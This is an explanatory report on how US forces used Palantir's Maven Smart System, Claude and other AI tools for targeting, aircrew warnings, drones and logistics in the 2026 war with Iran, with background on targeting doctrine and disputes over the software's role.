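# US military use of Palantir's Maven and other AI systems in the 2026 Iran war

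## The war, Project Maven and the way the US military chooses targets

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is a software platform that US forces use to combine intelligence on one map, find possible targets and plan strikes against them. Palantir, an American data-analytics company, builds most of it. US forces relied on MSS and other AI tools in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. They reported striking more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. People disagree about how much the software contributed to that total and to the mistakes. The disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how an American headquarters chooses targets.

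### The war since 28 February 2026

US and Israeli forces began attacking Iran on the morning of 28 February. They hit hundreds of sites across the country, and the opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many senior officials and commanders. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, listed Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, missile and drone launch sites and airfields among the targets. A missile also hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab that morning. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and it blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf.

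The US government named its air and missile campaign Operation Epic Fury. The first phase lasted 38 days, until a two-week ceasefire took effect on 8 April. The war did not end in April, and the figure of 13,000 targets does not include any targets US forces have struck since.

Israel bombed Lebanon heavily on the first day of the ceasefire, and Iran resumed its blockade of the strait. When talks in Islamabad failed on 12–13 April, the United States began its own naval blockade. Washington declared the ceasefire indefinite on 21 April, and on 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. It lifted both blockades and set out a two-month negotiating period, which opened with talks on 21 June, according to The Jakarta Post's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026). Four days later an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait. Several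 days of strikes and counterstrikes followed before the two sides agreed to stop, as a US official said in Deccan Chronicle's *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026).

That truce lasted ten days, collapsing on 8 July after new Iranian attacks on commercial ships. US forces attacked Iran for two days that week, but an American official told Al Jazeera that Washington remained committed to negotiations, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran war* (2026).

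The conflict remains unresolved. Several days of talks between Iran and Qatari mediators in early November changed the proposals but brought no breakthrough, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 7 December. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than early in the war. The United States was again blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was claiming control of the Strait of Hormuz. An American F-16 had crashed near the strait on 4 December. CENTCOM's preliminary explanation was a targeting error by another US aircraft, according to PBS News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026).

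### Project Maven before the war

MSS came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program, and people often use the two names interchangeably. The program also includes other work, such as the computer-vision models that pick out objects in images. MSS is the platform that displays those models' results alongside many other feeds.

Project Maven began in 2017 in response to a glut of drone video. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than the available analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery.

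Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer who had arrived at the Pentagon in 2016, argued that the Defense Department should build its strategy around AI. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study (Probasco, 2024), says Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work took his advice. In 2017 Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, the group that ran Maven, and put Cukor in charge. The aim was to get deep learning, a kind of AI that learns to recognize objects from large numbers of examples, into a combat zone within six months of funding, while most defense programs take years or decades. By December, military intelligence staff were already using the first tools against ISIS, according to the think tank CNAS (2017).

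Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against the company's military work. Palantir stepped in soon afterward and has been the main industry partner ever since. Some accounts give Google a bigger role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, for instance, says Google "designed Maven", which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 memo because the Pentagon set up the program and Google worked on it. Other companies have also helped Palantir build MSS. Probasco counted at least 21 private software and AI companies involved in its development, and her interviews suggested there may have been as many as 70.

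The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, helped turn Maven from an aid for video analysts into a targeting platform. Cukor wanted to connect the people who find targets with the people who fire on them, and he found an ally in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's AI fires officer. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers practiced the whole sequence from spotting a possible target to firing on it, first in simulation and eventually with live rounds, while developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. After soldiers noticed that one algorithm did worse as the weather changed, the developers reworked it with them.

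General Michael Kurilla championed the system at the corps and later as commander of CENTCOM, so the headquarters that ran the 2026 campaign already had experience with it. Probasco chose the case because she regarded it as a success, and she drew much of this account from interviews with people who had built or used MSS, so it is better evidence of how the system came about than of how well it works.

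Project Maven started in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security. In 2022, according to CSIS, the Biden administration split it in two. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took the geospatial work, including the production of computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licenses and managed the text-processing functions. This division lasted until March 2026, when the Pentagon's leadership ordered all of MSS moved to the CDAO.

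In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, onto classified networks. A large language model is an AI model that learns from text and can answer questions or summarize documents. In May 2025 the maximum value of Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion.

### From a commander's request to a tasking order

Long before Maven, American staffs had a set procedure for choosing targets. Defense One summarizes it in six steps, which it credits to Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. The official version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), is much longer. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else. It therefore describes how CENTCOM's staff should have worked in 2026, but doesn't prove that they worked that way.

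A commander begins by asking for options, which in doctrine means setting objectives, ranking priorities and deciding who may approve what. The staff rarely start from nothing, because a regional headquarters such as CENTCOM keeps a database of targets for wars it may have to fight.

Intelligence staff build that database, which can have thousands of entries. When an analyst nominates a radar station, for example, the staff open an electronic folder on it and add details in stages, including what the station does, what depends on it and exactly where a weapon should hit. A validation board then checks that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. The station goes onto a list of approved targets only after this check.

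In a further, optional check that the military calls vetting, intelligence agencies review whether the staff have correctly understood what a site is for. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, saying it would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases, where the staff might have mistaken a site's function or the site has both civilian and military uses. That is a sensible argument when analysts are scarce, but it means that a site nobody thought risky may never be vetted.

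The no-strike list is a separate document covering places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. Nothing on it counts as a target, and the staff should update it continuously. But the list only works for places that someone has identified correctly. If the records still describe a school as part of a barracks, the school can be in the target database, and the no-strike list doesn't help unless someone has also added the school to it.

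The next job is to match weapons to targets, which the military calls weaponeering. Specialists calculate which weapon to use and how many, based on the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants and the angle at which the weapon would arrive. Trained staff also estimate the likely harm to civilians and nearby buildings. If they expect that harm to exceed a set limit, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. The Joint Chiefs say nobody should settle such a decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

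Legal review comes fourth in Joshi's sequence, but in doctrine it runs through the whole cycle, starting with the validation board. Military lawyers advise the commander, who makes the decision. For a normally civilian building, the lawyer asks whether it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even if both are true, the attack is unlawful if the commander should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with that advantage. A school or hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but if it is on the no-strike list, the commander has to request its removal from the list before anyone can lawfully authorize a strike.

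Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders, which normally cover a day at a time. Before each period the commander approves a ranked list of targets. If the list holds more targets than the available forces can attack, the staff draw a line where they expect to run out of aircraft or weapons. Finding targets faster does not by itself increase the number that the forces can attack. The orders assign forces to the targets, and the units plan their own missions. After the attack, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

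The steps are formally sequential, but in practice they overlap, and staff go back to earlier ones when the situation changes. Defense One says Maven is useful because it compresses at least some of the steps.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The staff can do most of this work months ahead for an airfield or a missile factory. This is called deliberate targeting in military doctrine. Dynamic targeting is for targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, which the staff either knew about but had not scheduled or did not expect. A mobile missile launcher falls between the two, because planners may know it exists and decide in advance how to attack it without knowing where it will be.

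The Joint Chiefs divide dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People usually mean this sequence when they say "kill chain". A sensor detects something of interest. Other sensors confirm what it is and exactly where, then keep it in view. In the fourth step, the staff validate the target, check the no-strike list and other restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and get approval. This step can take a long time because it has so many requirements. Then someone passes the order, a unit attacks and analysts make a first estimate of the damage. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete the whole sequence by itself.

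Planned targets also pass through these steps, mainly so that people can confirm that the target is where they thought it was and still matters. The same general standards of care apply to targets of opportunity, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the staff may know less about these targets before attacking.

The difference between mobile and fixed targets matters when a strike goes wrong. If the target was a launcher about to drive off, the military may have had only minutes to act, and a rushed identification is an obvious possible cause. But if it was a building that had been in the database for years, somebody could have checked it long before the war, however fast operations moved once the war began.

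### Targets, strikes and decision support

Accounts of the war count targets, munitions, sorties and strikes, often loosely. In military doctrine, a target is a person, place or thing that does something for the enemy and that planners are considering for possible action, so a target may never be attacked. A munition is a single bomb, missile or shell. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. A strike is an attack, but the term is the least precise of the four because it can mean one weapon hitting one building or a whole mission.

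A bomber that takes off once and drops eight bombs on four targets has flown one sortie, used eight munitions and attacked four targets. It has also carried out either one strike or four, depending on who is counting. A total of 13,000 targets is therefore not a total of bombs or flights, and comparing it with another war's count of sorties would be a mistake.

Probasco calls MSS a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or advises a person who decides about the use of force. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, and Defense One reports that department policy still requires people to select all targets. By that standard, MSS is decision support. An officer who approves each suggestion after a few seconds is still formally using a decision-support system,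 because the term describes only who makes the decision, not how much thought goes into it.

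## How the Maven Smart System turns sensor data into a proposed strike

Most of what the public knows about how MSS works comes from demonstrations and exercises, and very little from the Iran war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used MSS for strike missions "across the entire battle space" in Operation Epic Fury, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A Pentagon spokesperson said the software can search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran.

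The best public view of the screens comes from a talk Stanley gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026, about two weeks into the war. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* has a transcript and captioned images of it. Stanley didn't mention Iran, and the satellite picture showed Woody Island, in the South China Sea. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) nonetheless presents the talk as an account of how US forces used MSS in Iran. The talk is good evidence of what the software can do, but not of which features CENTCOM relied on.

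### Putting the data on one map

CENTCOM's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data includes drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* also lists social media posts. MSS also takes in information about American forces, so that a staff officer can look up a friendly unit's supplies in the same place as targeting data on an enemy, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

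Many of these sources had their own data formats, and analysts used to carry results from one system to another by hand, sometimes as printouts. Cukor, Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. MSS depends on an ontology, an agreed list of the kinds of things in the data and how they can relate to each other. This lets MSS attach a drone's video detection and an intercepted radio signal to the record of the same missile launcher. Stanley said it took seven years to connect the data and the systems.

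Maven's output is a live map that all users share, although Probasco notes that what each person can see depends on their role and security clearance. The map shows friendly forces, possible targets and, in Stanley's demonstration, rings marking the reach of enemy weapons. A pilot can use it to plan a route around air defenses without choosing a target.

People still have to judge what the map shows. If two sources disagree about a site, someone has to work out which is right, and putting an outdated record on the map doesn't correct it.

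### How a detector labels a vehicle

The computer-vision models first scan the imagery. They take a satellite picture or a frame of video and output a set of boxes, each with a location and a label such as "truck". The boxes appear in yellow on the MSS user's screen, according to CSIS. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* explains that the agency produces many of these detections and also feeds them to several other platforms.

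Sandboxx identifies the models as convolutional neural networks, a standard design for working with images. Engineers train one on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on labeling data. During training, the network's early layers learn to detect simple patterns such as edges and corners, and later layers learn to combine these into larger ones, such as a row of wheels under a long cylinder.

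For each promising patch of a new image, the network calculates the corners of a box and a raw score for every category it knows. A common way to turn the raw scores into confidence scores is a formula called softmax:

confidence in a category = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all categories

If the raw scores for a patch are 3.0 for "launcher", 1.5 for "truck" and 0 for "neither", the formula gives confidences of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. Users set a confidence threshold, and the software hides any detection below it. Lowering the threshold catches more real launchers but produces more false alarms.

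A confidence score of 0.79 means a 79 percent chance that the object is a launcher only if engineers have checked the scores against known results and found that about 79 in 100 such detections are right. Even if a detector is well tested, its scores can become less reliable over new terrain or in different weather, a problem soldiers had noticed in the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the target is rare. If 20 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, a detector that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles will find 18 launchers and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 15 percent of its detections will be correct. An analyst still has to check the 118 flagged vehicles, but that is much less work than checking all 10,000.

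Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book. During one live raid, though, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Maven began training models on satellite images in 2020. NGA says Maven has improved its models until they match or beat people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it publishes no error rates with the claim. NGA has also started a pilot program to accredit computer-vision models. CSIS says human analysts are currently responsible for reviewing and validating the models' labels.

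### Why the same detector can't tell what a building is for

A launcher is recognizable from above because it needs a long tube or rail, a way to raise it and a heavy vehicle underneath to work. But a long block with a flat roof could be a barracks, a clinic or a school, and its use can change without changing the roof. A detector trained on roofs can correctly label the block "building" without showing who is inside.

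Images can show some clues to a building's use, such as a playground, a new wall with its own gate, or a crowd of small figures at the same hour each morning. Engineers could train a model to flag such signs, and software that compares old and new images could detect the wall. Both methods would require recent images of that site, and someone would need a reason to examine it. The results would still be indirect evidence, which an analyst would need to weigh against other sources, such as local maps, school websites or people who know the town.

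MSS usually gets a building's function from an intelligence database that people maintain, so better object detection doesn't correct a mistake in that database. Defense One reports that an old database record led to the strike on the school in Minab.

### From a detection to a target with a weapon assigned

Stanley told the conference that Project Maven began with the mistaken assumption that troops would win if they had AI. The team built good detectors, but then at a Scarlet Dragon exercise it saw operations center staff still working from whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. The detectors had sped up only one person's job, and the later steps were as slow as before.

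MSS therefore handles the later steps too. In the demonstration, a user right-clicks on a detected vehicle and picks "Nominate to board". This adds a card for the vehicle to a target board that the whole chain of command can see. The card moves through columns labeled deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA (battle damage assessment) and complete.

A target can come from a new detection or from the prewar target database, which takes thousands of people to build, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). For a fixed site from that database, the software mainly organizes the work that follows.

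The board has no column for legal review or for checking the no-strike list, and Stanley didn't say where those checks take place. In Probasco's 2024 account, soldiers narrow possible targets to the lawful and valid ones, and the software then sends a strike request up the chain of command for approval. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian reported in 2026 that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Officials' statements about Iran don't show how the staff used any automated legal check.

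Once a target is ready to be matched with a weapon, the user opens a tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. It uses the target, the available aircraft, vehicles and weapons, and the positions of friendly forces to produce a ranked list of options, from which a person has to choose. In the demonstration, commanders could adjust the ranking with sliders for time to target, distance, fuel and munitions, among other criteria, and the list kept updating as units moved. The top match for the detected vehicle was a Stryker armored vehicle with a heavy machine gun, a little over four minutes away. The sliders did not include expected harm to civilians, which doctrine treats as a separate estimate, so the top-ranked unit may still be the wrong choice.

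### Sending the order and assessing the damage

After someone approves the match, MSS can send the order electronically. Sandboxx says MSS first sent fire orders to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test. By 2023 it had generated artillery missions in Qatar during real operations by linking to the Army's artillery software. The Kentucky National Guard says one of its brigades used MSS there under CENTCOM's direction, and that the software sped up intelligence analysts' work without replacing them.

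Palantir representatives told Janes, a defense publisher, that the software could, for example, send a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot would then only have to confirm by releasing the missile, as Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. Palantir's UK defense lead said that each military decides how much of the process to automate, within the law. Both were speaking generally, and Palantir did not tie these statements to Iran.

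The last stage starts with video or images of the target after the attack. In Stanley's demonstration, a panel recorded separate judgments on physical damage, whether the target could still function, and damage to anything nearby. Each entry read "greater than 95 percent".

It isn't clear from the panel how much of this the software worked out. In 2024, Probasco described MSS as a place to store analysts' damage assessments. Klare says the 2026 version can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists. If so, a mistaken report could send aircraft back to a site already destroyed, or leave a working launcher off the next list, unless someone checks the report first.

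### The language models

Computer vision handles pictures. For text, and for questions in ordinary English, MSS uses Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects large language models to the rest of the software. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe several tools:

- Maven Threads lets users upload documents and analyze them.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organization's own information and software.
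- Maven Logic lets people who can't program build and test small functions that call on a language model.
- A disclosure tool includes a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

An assistant of this sort turns a request into calls to other software. If an officer asks which launchers have moved near a certain town since yesterday, the language model writes a query and the database returns the matching detections. The model then writes a readable answer from those records, without examining the satellite images itself. Its mistakes differ from a detector's. It may search the wrong area, leave out an important record or state something that none of the records support. The officer can catch these mistakes by opening the original records, but that uses some of the time the assistant saved.

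Palantir demonstrated AIP in 2023, before Anthropic was involved. *A military chatbot can create battle plans* reports that the demonstration used other language models, including Dolly, Flan-T5 and GPT-NeoX. In the invented scenario, a separate object detector found an enemy tank, a drone confirmed it was there, and the chatbot proposed three courses of action. The demonstration showed features Palantir planned to build, but it had the same division of labor between the object detector and the language model.

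According to Scientific American, Claude became available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to the "secret" level. The main targeting functions of MSS already existed by then. Probasco's August 2024 study covers the detectors, the map, the approval of strike requests and the storage of damage assessments. Palantir was advertising "targeting workflows" that year, before it announced its partnership with Anthropic.

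### Did Claude recommend targets?

Accounts of the Iran war differ on how much Claude did. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* summarizes the same report as being about Maven "powered by Claude", and cites Bloomberg's sources for the claim that Claude is central to the Maven Smart System.

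Defense One reports that Claude does not directly provide targeting recommendations. Its account, which again relies on Joshi, is that Claude helps synchronize the other modules and AI models and serves as a sophisticated interface for the person using them. MSS could run without Claude, though people would presumably have to do more by hand. Kevin Baker argues in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* that Maven had become part of the military's infrastructure while the public debated Claude.

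The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Post's claim, as The Decoder relays it, is about the whole system, while Defense One describes one part of it. Detectors and databases could have supplied the sites and their coordinates while Claude fetched and arranged the results.

If an officer asks Claude which of 50 sites matter most and Claude ranks them, that ranking is a recommendation in the ordinary sense, even though Claude didn't find any of the sites. Claude is only an interface if the officer sets the criteria and the software sorts the list.

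Defense One's evidence for the narrower role is thin. A longer version of its argument, Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), calls its account of how MSS fits together "somewhat speculative" and says that Claude coordinates the other modules without specifying how. The Pentagon's description of MSS includes drafting courses of action, which is more than passing messages between modules. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Two days before the war, Anthropic (2026) listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's uses of Claude.

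Forecast International's claim that Claude does not do object detection in MSS is better supported, because specialized models were doing that job years earlier. Claude probably helped sort and prioritize targets in Iran, as the Post's report implies. None of these accounts identifies an Iranian target that Claude proposed, or shows what an officer asked it and what it answered.

### An invented example: one missile launcher

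Every detail of the following case is invented. The clicks follow Stanley's demonstration and the checks follow the Joint Chiefs' targeting doctrine.

At 9:00 a satellite photographs a valley. A detector draws a box around a vehicle beside a warehouse and labels it "launcher", with a confidence of 0.79. An analyst opens the image and compares it with the previous day's, which shows an empty yard. She asks a language-model assistant for recent reports about the valley. It summarizes two but leaves out their dates, so she reads the originals and finds that one is three years old.

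The newer report mentions a missile unit, so she requests a drone. At 9:20 the drone's video shows a raised tube on a heavy truck. She confirms the label and nominates the vehicle, and a card appears in the "dynamic" column.

The targeting staff now check the location against the no-strike list and find a clinic 300 meters away. They validate the launcher as a military target, work out which weapons would destroy it and estimate the danger to the clinic and to anyone in the warehouse. A lawyer advises that a small guided bomb would be lawful and a larger one might not be. The officer with authority to approve the strike agrees to the small bomb, and the card moves to "pending pairing".

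The recommender then compares three options. Palantir hasn't published its formula, but a simple version would score each option from 0 to 1 on several criteria, multiply each score by the commander's weight for that criterion and add up the results. In this example, speed has a weight of 0.5, weapon fit 0.3 and fuel 0.2.

| Option | Speed | Weapon fit | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter already in the air | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
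| Armed drone | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Missile from a ship | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

The fighter ranks first because the commander gives speed the most weight. If the weights were 0.2 for speed and 0.5 for fuel, the drone would rank first, scoring 0.76 to the fighter's 0.58. The officer picks the fighter after checking that it is carrying the small bomb.

MSS sends the order to the aircraft at 9:41. After the first drone's operator, who is still watching, reports that the truck hasn't moved and nobody has come out of the warehouse, the pilot releases the bomb.

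Ten minutes later the video shows a burning wreck and an undamaged clinic. An analyst records the vehicle as physically destroyed but leaves the entry on its function open, because missile fuel usually causes a second explosion and there was none. The truck may have been carrying an empty tube or been a decoy. A detector that works from shape would label a good decoy as a launcher.

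## Other AI systems US forces used in the war

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed in March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran but didn't name them, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). CENTCOM had said the week before that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

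Journalists and analysts have tried to identify the other AI systems US forces used in the war. Some of their claims rest on statements by officials who ran the software, and others on a single unsourced sentence. A contract is also weak evidence, because it shows that the Pentagon bought a product but not that anyone used it in Iran.

### Warning aircrews

The best-documented tool on these lists gives aircrews intelligence about Iranian threats. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it at a Senate hearing on 12 May (Air Force Times, 2026). He said the command realized on the first day of the war that its aircraft were in danger, including its MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones that crews fly from ground control stations. A small team of AI and technology specialists put together a way to warn the crews faster.

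The intelligence was Top Secret, so the team had to produce a version at the lower Secret level before it could go to a cockpit or ground station. Conley said people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a crew. Nine crew members using AI "bots" could do it in two or three seconds.

If an intelligence agency learned that an Iranian missile battery had moved onto a Reaper's route, its original report might reveal which satellite or radio intercept the information came from. The Reaper's crew would need only the battery's location and the range of its missiles, so the bots would have to keep the location and remove the source. A Reaper flying at 200 miles an hour would cover 65 to 100 miles in the time people used to take to do this.

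Air Force Times doesn't name the product or its maker. HeliOps describes a collection of systems, so the "tool" may be several bots working together. Conley's account suggests the command's own staff assembled it from AI software they already had.

Conley also said that the team put people "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". This usually means that people supervise the software and can step in, but don't approve each message. By that description, the warning tool ran with less human control than MSS does in a strike, where a person has to approve the target and pick the weapon. The tool only sent information, but a bot could still cause serious harm by leaving a secret source in the Secret version, or by getting a location wrong and sending a crew toward the missiles.

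Conley was in a good position to know whether his crews used the tool, but his claim that it had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days is harder to judge. He said the command had data to support this, but the report of his testimony gives no number. By then Iran had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers and had shot down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack plane. Losses might have been higher without the warnings, so these figures don't disprove his claim. Testing it would require data on how often a warning made a crew change course and how many of those aircraft Iran would otherwise have hit.

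The two or three seconds also cover only the delivery of the warning. If an agency takes an hour to notice that a missile battery has moved, the crew learns of the move an hour late.

Conley also told the senators that analysts use AI to process drone video and other complex data and share the results in seconds, which could otherwise take hours. He didn't name that software either, and it may overlap with Maven's. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reports that some military officials say they have produced intelligence reports that "no human hands" touched, but it doesn't tie those reports to Iran.

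### Combining sensor data

Lattice is software from Anduril, an American defense company. It links radars, cameras and other sensors, tracks what they detect and can send instructions to drones and other machines. It does some of the same work as MSS, but Anduril designed it more for controlling equipment in the field than for running a headquarters.

The evidence that US forces used Lattice against Iran is much weaker than the evidence for Conley's tool. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says in one sentence that Lattice combined sensor data to support "situational awareness and autonomous operations". The author, Patricia Brennan, is an Air Force lieutenant colonel and may know more than she wrote, but she cites no official for the claim and doesn't identify a unit, place or weapon.

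US forces may well have used Lattice somewhere in the region, but Brennan's sentence doesn't show how much autonomy the system had. "Autonomous operations" could describe a camera that turns by itself to follow a drone or an interceptor that launches without an order.

### Attack drones

The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is a one-way attack drone that flies into its target and explodes. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, makes it. The design is a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, but LUCAS is much lighter, weighing at most 180 pounds. Each one costs about $35,000, according to Defense News (2026).

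CENTCOM announced a squadron of these drones, Task Force Scorpion Strike, on 3 December 2025. Later that month the squadron launched one from a ship in the Gulf, the first such launch from a naval vessel, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*.

CENTCOM has confirmed that US forces used LUCAS in the war. According to Task & Purpose, it said the squadron had used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time in the opening hours of Operation Epic Fury. The headline of Prentis (2026), in *The American Shahed*, conflicts with that statement by dating the first attack on Iran with such drones to July. CENTCOM said in July that it had used both aerial and sea drones of this type, so it may have been the sea drones that were used for the first time that month.

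The LUCAS drone was new to combat, but nobody has shown that it used AI to choose its targets. Before the war, Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) called it "largely autonomous". That may only mean that it flies itself to coordinates someone entered before launch. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that early Tomahawk missiles could already do this by comparing the ground below with a stored map. CENTCOM's announcement, as quoted by Task & Purpose, describes the drones as "low-cost" and doesn't mention AI.

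Officials have described more fighting by the Reapers. Conley said these drones destroyed hundreds of targets, and people flew them by remote control. The Pentagon is also developing swarms of drones that coordinate with each other. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that the Pentagon's semi-autonomous swarm program, Swarm Forge, was still in testing.

### Drone defense and cyber operations

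Iran fired drones at American bases throughout the region, and shooting them down is an obvious use for AI because there is so little time to react. Some of this technology dates from the 1980s, when the US military deployed two air defense systems, Patriot and Aegis, with software that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator activated it, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. They don't say whether crews used this mode against Iranian drones.

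It is reasonable to guess that US forces used AI to defend against drones in this war, but no such use has been documented yet, and officials have been vague about drone defense. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command (Transcom), told reporters in April that other forces usually protect his against drones, but he didn't describe their equipment. Stanley complained to Congress about firing multimillion-dollar missiles at $20,000 drones and said the Pentagon was acting to fix this. He didn't credit any AI system with solving the problem in Iran.

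The evidence that US forces used AI in cyber operations is equally weak. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* covers all three subjects, but Cooper's remarks on AI in the article concern planning and finding targets. American hackers may have used AI, since language models can find flaws in software and write code. But cyberattacks don't require AI, and the headline's mention of both isn't evidence that the cyber operations used it.

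### Logistics

Transcom moves troops and cargo around the world and takes wounded personnel to hospitals. In April, Reed said that "smart" systems were helping his staff see what was happening across the network and develop options faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). Transcom was sending aircraft through alternative airfields and storing fuel in more places. Reed spoke in general terms and didn't make clear which of these decisions had involved AI.

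When the war began, Transcom moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of its operations center. Staff brought them problems, and Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told the team to deliver a basic working tool within 24 hours and then improve it with the users. The team built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, Samuelson told Vincent in the fall (2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

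One of them was for Transcom's political adviser, who was receiving a flood of State Department cables. A cable might report that a government was closing its airspace to American military flights, and planners would have to find another route. The tool read hundreds of pages as they came in, picked out the cables likely to affect Transcom and summarized them. It could also answer questions about them.

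Another app gave Reed a morning summary of the previous 24 hours, including what had moved and how many shipments or flights were late. Samuelson said it took about 15 seconds to do what used to take a team of four or five people hours. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, and if the software overlooked a cable about closed airspace, a planner could send a cargo plane on a route it wasn't allowed to fly.

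Samuelson ran this work and spoke on the record, so there is little reason to doubt that Transcom used the apps. But the apps were part of Maven, because the team connected and deployed everything in MSS. It used the same ontology that links a drone's detection to the record of a missile launcher, which can also hold a record of a cargo flight.

The Pentagon's War Data Platform, which combines data for military operations and intelligence, also supported logistics in the war. Stanley told Congress that the platform had opened two-way sharing of data from GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which the military uses to manage patient evacuations. AI tools like Transcom's depend on data sharing, though the sharing isn't itself AI.

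### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, where staff can use commercial language models for everyday work. Stanley testified that it had more than 1.2 million users by May. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports almost 1.7 million by early July. Staff had also used it to deploy more than 60,000 AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a task in several steps.

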